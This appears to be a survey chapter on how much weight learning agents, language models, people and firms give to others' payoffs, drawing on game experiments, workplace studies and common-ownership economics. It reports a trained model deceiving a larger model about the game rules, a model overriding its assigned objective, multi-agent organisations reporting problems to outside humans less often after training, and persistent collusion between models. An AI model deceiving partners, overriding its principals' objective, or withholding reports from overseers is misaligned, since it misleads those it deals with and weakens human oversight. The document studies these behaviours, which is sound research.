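The learning agents in the last two sections began with no knowledge of the world and cooperated only if training led them to. Language models start with habits learned from human writing, which often include cooperating with strangers, and people can tell them in plain words whose payoffs to value. Researchers have therefore tried both training and instructions to make a model give some weight to others' payoffs, and have studied what happens when it interacts with a model that gives them none.

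### Training on the sum of rewards

The clearest test is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands are always different. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send each other one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game splits the coins in proportion to them. Both hands and both requests then become public, so each player can see whether the other lied.

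The players' combined payoff is highest when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so each would average 50 a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, so each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a small model by current standards, in three ways. Some copies learned from their own reward, some from the sum of both players' rewards (α = 1), and some through Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches reciprocity. These are the average rewards per round:

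| First model's training | Second model's training | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

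Models trained on the sum did almost perfectly with each other but very badly with a selfish partner, averaging 17.5. A player can guarantee itself an average of 25 by asking for all ten coins whenever it has the winning hand, because it then gets at least five. The caring models must therefore have sometimes asked for fewer than ten even when the coins were worth more to them. An agent with α = 1 has no reason to do that, so the selfish models gained from the caring models' mistakes as well as from their concern for their partner's payoff.

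Suppose two developers each choose between selfish training and training on the sum. If the other developer trains on the sum, switching to selfish training raises a model's reward only from 49.9 to 50.6. If the other developer trains selfishly, switching to training on the sum lowers the model's reward from 27.5 to 17.5. The 0.7-point gain from cheating is much smaller than the 10-point loss from being the only one to cooperate. Developers who could verify each other's training would therefore have little reason to break an agreement to train on the sum.

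Piche and colleagues also trained several families of open models, each on its own rewards, in this game and two others. All of them ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out more cooperative. They also trained a selfish model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with little reasoning. The selfish model learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. The larger model accepted this claim. The same thing happened with GPT-5 Nano, though there was only one training run.

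### Teaching models to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment depends on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much more an agent earns from some point in a game onwards than it does in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

own advantage + β × (own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most) × other's advantage

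β sets the strength of the second term, and β = 0 gives selfish training. The whole factor multiplying the other player's advantage acts like an α that changes during the game. It is positive when the agent has recently done better than usual, so training favours moves that help the other player, and negative when the agent has done worse, so training favours moves that hurt the other player. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished model uses only the information available to any player.

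In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with our standard payoffs, models trained in this way averaged 2.96 a round with each other, out of a possible 3. Models trained with β = 0 averaged 1. In Trust-and-Split, the reciprocating models lost only slightly to selfish ones (26.2 against 30.0) and earned close to what a selfish model would have earned in their place. Piche and colleagues then trained a new selfish model against a fixed reciprocating one. The new model learned to cooperate because it could not earn more any other way. This is a harder test than a match against a fixed defector, since a real competitor could keep adapting.

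The reciprocating models were not especially generous. They earned more than partners trained on the sum of payoffs, and in a similar game without messages they scored 134 while an unconditional cooperator scored 103. This method, like the one Weis and colleagues used to train their networks, does not protect a partner who never retaliates.

The training was also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The 41.6 in the table is the average over all eight, so if those two earned 27.5, the score for greedy play, the other six must have averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. They also tried instructing a model to play tit-for-tat instead of training it. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two games about dividing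 things.

### Help that costs the helper

Researchers can also ask an agent to give up some of its own payoff for something that mainly benefits another agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives each of two agents a case in which it must choose an option. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can spend its turn answering a question of its own, which is worth 0.35, or it can look up the danger in the other's case and post a warning, which reduces its payoff by k. If both agents' final choices are correct, they earn a team reward.

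In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that looking up the danger always secured the team reward and not looking always lost it. The reward was worth 1 in total, and the experiment varied how much of it went to the agent. Helping brings the agent its share of the reward and costs it k plus the 0.35 that it could have earned. Looking only at its own payoff, it should help when

share ≥ 0.35 + k

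Malenfant calls the share α and writes the boundary as α* = 0.35 + k. We instead use α for the weight an agent gives to its partner's part of the team reward, so the agent should help when share + α × (1 − share) ≥ 0.35 + k. With a share of 0.25 and a cost k of 0.1, a selfish agent (α = 0) would not help, but an agent with α = 0.27 would.

Three models switched close to the selfish boundary. The table shows how often they helped when their share was 0.05 below it, exactly on it and 0.05 above it:

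| Model | Below | On the boundary | Above | Average error in the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% | 0.024 |

Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, helped more than half the time at every cost and share tested. Fable helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. It correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff, so it was not helping out of confusion. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. The experiment assigned each model its private payoff as its objective, so Fable disobeyed whoever set that objective by being generous to its partner.

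Opus is harder to describe with a single weight. It helped in 46% of all decisions where helping lowered its payoff, but in only 15% of those just below the boundary, so it must have helped more often when its share was even smaller. No fixed α can produce this pattern, because a larger share always makes helping more attractive.

When Malenfant replaced the scripted partner with another free agent, Fable appeared much less generous. It looked up the danger 56% of the time when this was free, 6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Its pairs never earned the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had closely followed its private payoff earlier, now helped 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70% at 0.30.

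The payoffs may help explain the difference. Each agent's share of the team reward is 0.50, and an agent gets a further 0.15 for choosing correctly in its own case. When helping costs 0.2, two agents that help each other get 0.45 each, and two that don't get 0.35 each. An agent that helps alone loses 0.20, while its partner gets 0.50. By the formulas for the prisoner's dilemma, α = 0.08 is enough to make an agent help a partner who also helps. But even α = 1 is not enough to make it help a partner who doesn't, because helping alone lowers the total payoff from 0.70 to 0.30. Fable may have cared about its partner but doubted that the partner would help. The experiment didn't measure what the models expected of each other, so we can't know whether this was the reason.

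Rewarding the group's success did not reliably teach models to help either. Malenfant automatically rewrote Muse's instructions to raise the group's score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while Muse's lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the original game, the best-looking option was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern, which made warnings unnecessary. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between how good an option looked and whether it was safe, and to zero when the worst-looking option was the unsafe one.

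### Instructing a model to care

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model's objective. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot or pass it on. Taking the pot ends the game, with three quarters going to the player who took it and a quarter to the other. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. If both players pass every time, they get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

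Suppose a player expects the other to take the pot on the next turn. Passing then lowers the player's own payoff but raises the other's by more. On turn n, it is worthwhile if

α ≥ (2n − 1) / (2n + 3)

The concern for the other player needed to keep passing rises from 0.2 on the first turn to 0.43 on the second and 0.69 on the fifth. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end take the pot immediately.

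Saponara and colleagues had data on about 160 people in each version, including six earlier choices each person had made about dividing points with a stranger. They gave eight language models one person's six choices at a time, with a score and a label for how much that person valued others' payoffs, and told the models to act accordingly. They switched off the models' extended reasoning and recorded each model's probability of taking the pot on each turn.

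More prosocial profiles made the models less likely to take the pot on every turn except the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where taking the pot is better for both players. As in the calculation, the models were generally more likely to take the pot later in the game. The profiles also reduced the average gap between the models' probabilities and the human ones, from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with equal shares.

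The models matched people poorly before these improvements. In the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models matched people less well than a coin toss on every turn would have, even with the profiles. Three models also failed most of a test of the rules, yet one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, came closest to the human results in the other version. Models can evidently associate the word "prosocial" with passing without understanding the game very well.

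A second experiment estimated the weights themselves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about a resource that can run out. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so the models didn't have to guess what it would do. From thousands of choices, Abels and colleagues estimated how each model divided weight between its own money and its partner's. A model that gives its partner's money no weight is selfish, and one that gives it half the weight has α = 1.

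When the models were not told what to value, the partner's share was close to zero in all three games. But when the same models made simple one-off choices about dividing money, the partner's share was about one half. Predicting the models' play from these choices would therefore have overestimated their concern for the partner.

The models mostly followed instructions. They gave the partner an average share of 0.05 when told to care only about themselves, and 0.93 when told to care only about the partner. Other instructions had less consistent effects across games. For example, models told to care only about the environment gave it almost all the weight in the game about a shared loss, but only 42% in the game about a resource. A designer who writes "give equal weight to others" in a prompt should check that the instruction works in the setting where the agent will be used.

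A moral context seems to influence models less than telling them directly what to value, as Abels and colleagues did. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading models of early 2025 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoffs.

### Training on moral rewards

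Developers can also build the motive into a model through further training. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this with a small Gemma model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes their reward as the payoff from the game plus a weighted moral judgement of the action. Their moral rewards included a utilitarian one that depended on the pair's total payoff and a deontological (duty-based) one that penalised defecting on a partner who had just cooperated.

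The total-payoff reward and the duty-based penalty differ most when the partner is selfish. A model that maximises the total payoff keeps cooperating with a defector, as any agent with α = 1 does in our standard dilemma. The duty-based penalty never applies when a model defects against a defector. If the penalty is greater than 2, it removes the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner.

*MoralReason* (2025) reports that the models Tennant and colleagues trained kept their moral behaviour in new games, but notes that these games were so similar to the training games that the result is weak evidence of a general change.

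*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on examples instead of using trial and error. The examples showed the calculated choices of either a purely selfish player or one of Alger and Weibull's moralists in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. With this method, someone has to work out the right choice for each example in advance, which is much harder outside a small game.

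### Reasoning models and free-riding

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This could help them work out the benefits of cooperation, or help them work out that a free-rider gains even more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that it helped early reasoning models work out the advantage of free-riding.

Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members reward or punish each other. Each group had its own pot, with a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven join the same group, the earlier formula gives a threshold of α = 0.56 for contributing.

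| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding (5 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini (reasoning, low effort) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning, medium effort) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning, high effort) | 12.6 | 30% |

The o3-mini agents contributed more when they reasoned more. At high reasoning effort, however, they earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment, which takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, outweighed the gains from cooperating.

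Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't always make models selfish. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine city districts that were most pleasant when half full. A slightly overcrowded district was better to live in than a slightly empty one, so an agent could gain from a move that lowered total satisfaction. The prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's, but not how to weigh the two. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first, although a public message board made them more altruistic. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reasoning models, put the group first.

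In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All four of Anthropic's frontier models fell between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models were at 6.3% or below. People cooperated about 37% of the time in comparable experiments.

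In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was best for everyone. These results suggest that the reasoning models understood the game better and were not generally more selfish.

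Models from one developer can also change quickly. In the centipede game that ends with equal shares, GPT-5.1 always passed when given no profile, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn onwards. Both had their reasoning switched off. A company that relies on a model to cooperate would have to retest it after every update.

### One reward for nine agents

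Most of these experiments have two players, last no more than 15 rounds and state the payoffs in the prompt. Agents doing real work are rarely told what each action is worth to everyone it affects. They have to notice that a choice harms somebody before they can weigh it, and in a larger group they may not know who caused the harm. Models can also recognise a famous game from their training text, so Piche and colleagues left out the name "prisoner's dilemma" and called the moves A and B.

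In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to act as a whole organisation on tasks closer to ordinary work, such as writing software, trading and research. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies share files and a message board, and work for up to five hours in training. Each copy learns from the organisation's total reward, with no estimate of individual contributions, so α = 1 for all of them.

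Such a reward makes credit assignment hard, as it did for the simpler learners, but the organisations still improved. Over 200 training steps, their average score on 16 held-out tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With eight hires, the trained model beat a single copy of itself on 12 of the 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. Two other models without this training did worse as organisations than alone on most tests.

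Nine agents also produce far more text than one. Zarov and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons, one with a single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation and one with eight agents that worked separately before a ninth run of the model picked the best answer:

| Test | One agent | One agent, same amount of text | Eight separate agents | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
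| Advanced olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

On the tests where the organisation beat a single agent, the single agent made up about four fifths of the difference when it was allowed to write more. The clearest benefit of working together was speed, since the organisation reached a similar average score in about a third of the time.

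The agents also learned to divide their work. In software projects, "lead" roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of opening plans that gave each agent its own component to build fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The share of organisations in which a member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists planned or offered help to teammates in nearly 60% of runs, up from 10%.

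We would expect this from agents that gain from one another's success, but the shared reward may not be the only cause. The organisation had a chief executive from the start, and training penalised it for hiring fewer specialists than it was allowed. Zarov and colleagues also had too little computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison.

### Does a team reward teach concern for others?

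Zarov and colleagues then tested the model at ten points in its training, using games where each agent had its own payoff. If training on a shared reward had taught it to value other agents' payoffs in general, it should have become more cooperative.

In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their tokens on average early in training. Average contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and returned to about half by the end. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

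In a stag hunt with eight agents, the hunt succeeded only if at least six chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. After training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning didn't become more openly selfish, but they wrote more about the risk that too few others would join. Greater concern for others should make agents accept more of that risk. Either the training did not increase their concern, or they lost confidence in one another faster than their concern grew.

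Another game divided the eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them into a pool that benefited everyone, or spend them on harming the other team. Early in training, the agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. This fell to about 2% and then rose to between 10% and 12%. As they spent less on harm, the agents mostly kept the extra tokens or gave them to their own team. The shared pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

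Three further scenarios tested how the organisation treated the humans overseeing it. The agents continued to refuse nearly all harmful acts. In all three scenarios, however, they became less likely to report problems to humans outside the organisation, and reporting recovered by the end of training in only one. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents reported less because training never rewarded outside reports, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. A model trained alone on the same tasks might have changed in the same way.

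Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that collusion between language models can outlast the incentive that produced it. A designer who finds agents cooperating against outsiders may therefore be unable to stop them by changing their rewards.

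## Experiments and workplace studies with people

An experimenter can set α in a learning agent's reward or a language model's instructions. But people already have their own concern for others, so researchers have to measure it and then test whether people with more of it cooperate more.

### Measuring concern for others

The simplest measure is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger has no say and can't reward or punish the giver, so a gift suggests real concern. But the game doesn't reveal the value of α, because each dollar given away costs the giver exactly a dollar. By the formula used so far, anyone with α below 1 would keep everything and anyone with α above 1 would give everything away. People who give part of the money must have something else in mind, such as fairness.

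Tests of social value orientation, the psychologists' name for how much weight people put on their own and others' outcomes, vary the price of giving. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe three such tests. One of them asks nine questions, each with three ways to divide points between oneself and another person. Here is an example, with the range of α that would lead someone to choose each option:

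| Type of choice | Points for self | Points for other | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 500 | 500 | above 0.3 |
| Individualist | 560 | 300 | −0.33 to 0.3 |
| Competitive | 490 | 90 | below −0.33 |

Anyone who makes the same type of choice at least six times is labelled with that type. Only about 12% of people are labelled competitors. The prosocial label covers both people who like equal shares and people with a moderate concern for others. Someone with α = 0.4, for example, would choose the equal split in this test but would still defect on a cooperator in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold for cooperating is 2/3. The other two tests give a score in degrees instead of a label, where 0° is selfish and 45° is equal concern for oneself and the other person.

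### How well the measures predict cooperation

In *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) combined the results of earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. If half of all people are prosocial and half cooperate, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of prosocial people cooperate, compared with 35% of everyone else.

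The correlation was 0.39 in experiments that paid nothing and 0.23 in those that paid money. In the same example, 0.23 means about 62% against 38%. The lower figure is the better guide to behaviour that requires people to give something up. A later analysis of many personality traits across several kinds of game, by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), found no trait with a correlation above 0.26.

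Pletzer and colleagues found that expectations partly explain the modest link between valuing others' payoffs and cooperating. Prosocial people expected more cooperation from others, and individualists and competitors were also more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to.

In the standard dilemma, a fixed α would if anything produce the opposite pattern, because a player who expects cooperation needs a higher α to cooperate. People may be reciprocating, or they may assume that others will do what they do. In either case, an engineer who raises an agent's α without changing its expectations may get less extra cooperation than the human correlation suggests.

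### Altruism in repeated games

Selfish people also have a reason to cooperate if they will meet again, so concern for others should matter less in repeated games. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8 units, depending on the version. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, and the partner couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

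Most of the players then chose how to divide $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part in a later experiment. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

In this version of the dilemma, the α needed to cooperate in a single meeting is the cost divided by the benefit. The table compares the four versions using each player's games with their last four partners, when they had experience of the game. Earnings are in units per partner, calculated from the mix of strategies people actually used.

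| Benefit ÷ cost | α needed in a single meeting | Earnings from always defecting | Earnings from the best strategy that opens with cooperation | Players who always defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 21.0 | 29.7 | 23% |

In the first version, the only equilibrium for selfish players is to always defect, because the accidental moves make threats too unreliable. The other three versions have equilibria in which players start by cooperating. People opened with cooperation 54% of the time in the first version and 76% of the time in the other three.

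Generosity predicted cooperation only in the first version, where people who gave something in the dictator game cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the other versions the difference was about 4 points, which could easily be chance. In those versions, the people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to defect every time, and they seem to have worked out that cooperating earned them more.

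The contrast between the versions is less certain than it looks. The first version had only 72 players in three sessions, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant only after the analysis accounted for characteristics such as gender and age.

Dreber and colleagues also asked whether a single weight on others' payoffs could explain everyone's play. A weight of 0.22 fitted the first version fairly well, since it made cooperative strategies about as attractive as defection. But when the benefit was four times the cost, the same weight favoured cooperating unconditionally or waiting for three defections in a row before retaliating, strategies that only 6% and 9% of players used, respectively. The dislike of unequal payoffs that Hughes and colleagues gave their learning agents explained people's play no better. It favoured opening with defection and then copying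 the partner, which almost nobody did in the three cooperative versions.

When asked why they would cooperate, 75% to 83% of players rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, whatever had happened in the previous round. Not wanting to upset the other player also mattered and predicted who cooperated.

Generous people were not measurably slower to retaliate, although the estimates are imprecise. They should have been slower if caring partners make weak threats because they are reluctant to punish. Generous people may have been more willing to cooperate again after punishing someone, but this depended on whether the analysis measured generosity by the size of a person's gift or only by whether they gave at all.

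Profit is a better explanation for leniency. After a partner's first defection, players kept cooperating 28% of the time in the first version and 63% in the others. When the benefit was four times the cost, players who waited for two defections before retaliating earned 29.7 per partner, while those who used grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, earned 24.0. Accidental defections were so common that players using grim trigger soon had no one left to cooperate with.

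This doesn't refute the theory of softened punishment, which concerns partners who know that they care about each other, whereas these players were anonymous strangers. The game was also poorly suited to testing for the problem, because its two thresholds are equal. A player stays willing to punish a defector right up to the α at which cooperation needs no threat. Concern for others also had little room to increase cooperation in the three cooperative versions, because δ was 0.875 and selfish players would need at most 0.5 if there were no accidents.

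That may also explain why Balliet and colleagues, who had expected social value orientation to matter more in one-shot games than in repeated ones, found no such difference. Selfish players have no equilibrium reason to cooperate in a repeated game if they know which round is the last or if accidents are too frequent. Grouping such games with ones like the last three versions here could hide the effect.

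### Concern that stops at the group

People often care more about members of their own group than about outsiders. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied the consequences of this using the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each contribution helps the contributor's group and harms another group.

Suppose there are two groups of three, and everyone has ten tokens. A token is worth 2 to a person who keeps it. Contributing it gives 1 to each member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 1 from each member of the other group. The contributor loses 1 overall, the two teammates gain 2 between them, and the outsiders lose 3. A person contributes if

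2 × (α towards teammates) − 3 × (α towards outsiders) ≥ 1

Someone with α = ½ towards teammates and α = 0 towards outsiders will contribute, and so will someone with α = 0 towards teammates and α = −⅓ towards outsiders. A contribution in this game therefore doesn't show whether the player was motivated by loyalty to teammates or hostility to outsiders.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated the two motives by adding a second pool, which helps the contributor's group just as much but leaves the other group alone. With the numbers above, this is what each person gets if everyone does the same thing with all their tokens:

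| What everyone does | Payoff to each person |
|---|---|
| Keeps the tokens | 20 |
| Contributes to the harmless pool | 30 |
| Contributes to the harmful pool | 0 |

People contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they contributed more to it but were no more aggressive towards the other group. Having the harmless pool available also reduced conflict between groups that played repeatedly. So much of the apparent aggression in the original game was probably people helping their own side in the only way the rules allowed.

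Groups formed in the laboratory have no history, and real rivals might treat each other worse. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These people were also reluctant to pay to harm the other group. In a new version, contributors could help either their own group alone or both groups, at the same cost to themselves. Anyone with even a slightly positive α towards outsiders should help both. However, people were more likely to help only their own group when there was more enmity between the groups.

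Group loyalty can therefore increase conflict even when members don't want to hurt outsiders, if helping the group harms outsiders and members ignore that harm. A designer who makes agents care about their own team can reduce this risk by ensuring they have a harmless way to help it, though this won't make them help anyone else.

### Fruit pickers who held back

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found a similar problem on a British fruit farm, where the outsider was the employer. The farm first paid pickers according to how much they picked relative to that day's average in their field. Later in the season it switched to piece rates, a fixed amount per kilo regardless of what others picked.

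Under relative pay, each picker's effort costs the others money. Suppose twenty pickers each get £100 multiplied by their own output and divided by the average output. If all of them pick 50 kg, they get £100 each. If one picks 60 kg, that person gets about £119, and the other nineteen lose about £1 each. The fast picker's gain equals the others' combined loss. If everyone picked only 25 kg, they would all still get £100, for much less work.

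Pickers' output per worker was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay. They had been holding back under relative pay, especially when they worked alongside friends. The farm switched everyone at once, so better conditions or more practice might explain part of the rise, but neither would explain why working near friends slowed pickers down under relative pay in particular.

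We can estimate how much concern this would take. If the burden of effort rises with its square and hourly pay is the same under both schemes, pickers in a large field who share the same α would pick √(1 − α) times as much under relative pay as under piece rates. A 50% rise under piece rates therefore implies an α of about 0.56. That is a lot of concern to feel for everyone in a field, given that a weight of 0.22 was enough to describe the students' cooperation in the first version of the repeated game.

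Another explanation is that the pickers were colluding. Even selfish pickers might hold back if they expected trouble from the others for working too fast. Collusion could also be easier among friends, so the effect of friendship doesn't show which explanation is right. Bandiera and colleagues tested the two explanations by comparing work on low plants, where pickers could see one another, with work on tall, dense bushes that hid them. The pickers held back to one another's benefit only where they could see one another.

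The pickers held back only when the others could see them, which rules out pure altruism, since someone who cared about the others' pay would also hold back unseen. They may have feared retaliation or just wanted to be liked. Either way, the farm lost output, so the workers' cooperation had the effect of collusion.

Friends can also affect work when nobody's effort changes anyone else's pay. *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) found that workers on piece rates produced more alongside friends abler than themselves and less alongside less able friends. Workers who were abler than their friends gave up about 10% of their earnings by slowing down. The 2005 study had found no overall effect of friends under piece rates, perhaps because the increases and decreases in output cancelled out. Some of what looks like concern for friends' pay may therefore be a wish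 to keep pace with them.

### Applying the human evidence to artificial agents

These researchers measured how much people already cared about others' payoffs, or changed the game or the pay, but none assigned people a level of concern. Generous people may also be more trusting or have learned different habits, so a designer can't infer from their extra cooperation what would happen if an agent's α rose and nothing else changed. An experimenter can test that more directly in simulation by training the same agent twice with different values of α.

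People also bring reputations and norms into the experiment. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) reviews evidence that people cooperate more when they are less anonymous, and that free-riding falls sharply when group members can punish one another. A fruit picker has an incentive to show restraint because he has to face the same colleagues the next morning. A software agent may lack that incentive if it keeps no memory of its partners or if its owner can replace it overnight, so a pay scheme that restrains people might not restrain it.

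The comparison between low plants and tall bushes is easy to repeat with software agents. If the agents avoid reducing one another's payoffs only when they can observe each other's actions, their restraint does not come from a high α, and their designer should look for reciprocity or collusion.

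## Firms that hold stakes in their rivals

The fruit pickers protected one another's pay, and their employer bore the cost. Competing firms with owners in common can similarly protect one another's profits at their customers' expense. A firm that buys shares in a rival (cross-ownership) gains when the rival does well. An investor who owns shares in both firms (common ownership) gains when either does well, and may prefer that they compete less. Large investors have to publish their shareholdings, so economists can calculate how much weight each firm would put on its rivals' profits if it served its owners' interests across all their holdings. It's much harder to find out whether managers behave that way.

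### From shareholdings to a weight on rivals

In 1984 the economist Julio Rotemberg proposed that a firm with diversified shareholders might maximise the value of their portfolios instead of its own profit. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) developed a general framework for such cases that separates an investor's financial interest in a firm from the investor's control over it.

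In this framework, firm A's profit weight on firm B is its α towards B, with profit as the payoff. To calculate it, we add up two products across all of A's investors and divide:

α = sum of (influence over A × share of B) / sum of (influence over A × share of A)

Researchers cannot observe an investor's influence directly, so they usually assume it is proportional to the investor's shareholding. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *The Common Ownership Hypothesis*, give an example in which one investor owns 20% of each of two firms. Each firm also has a second investor who owns 20% of it and none of the other firm, and small shareholders own the remaining 60%. Each firm's α towards the other is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or ½. A 20% stake has such a large effect because the formula gives small shareholders almost no influence, which leaves each firm's two large investors with equal say.

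Two firms can place different weights on each other's profits, and a weight can be greater than 1. If ten investors each own 1% of A and 3% of B, and small shareholders own the rest, A's weight (α) on B's profits is 3 and B's weight on A's is ⅓. A would then best meet its objective by transferring its profits to B at the expense of A's small shareholders, which economists call tunnelling.

### Two firms and their customers

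Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product at no cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If A produces q and B produces r, A's objective is its own profit plus α times B's profit, or (q + αr)(12 − q − r). For a given r, this is highest when 12 − 2q − (1 + α)r = 0. If both firms have the same α, each produces 12/(3 + α).

The customers' gain in the table is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay:

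| α | Price | Each firm's profit | Customers' gain | Total for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 64.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.50 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 61.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.14 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 5.51 | 17.9 | 21.0 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 54.0 |

When each firm values the other's profit, the two compete less and both earn more. At α = 1 they behave like a monopoly. But the firms gain only 4 between them, while their customers lose 14. Some customers recover part of this loss as shareholders, though Backus and colleagues point out that many households own no investments.

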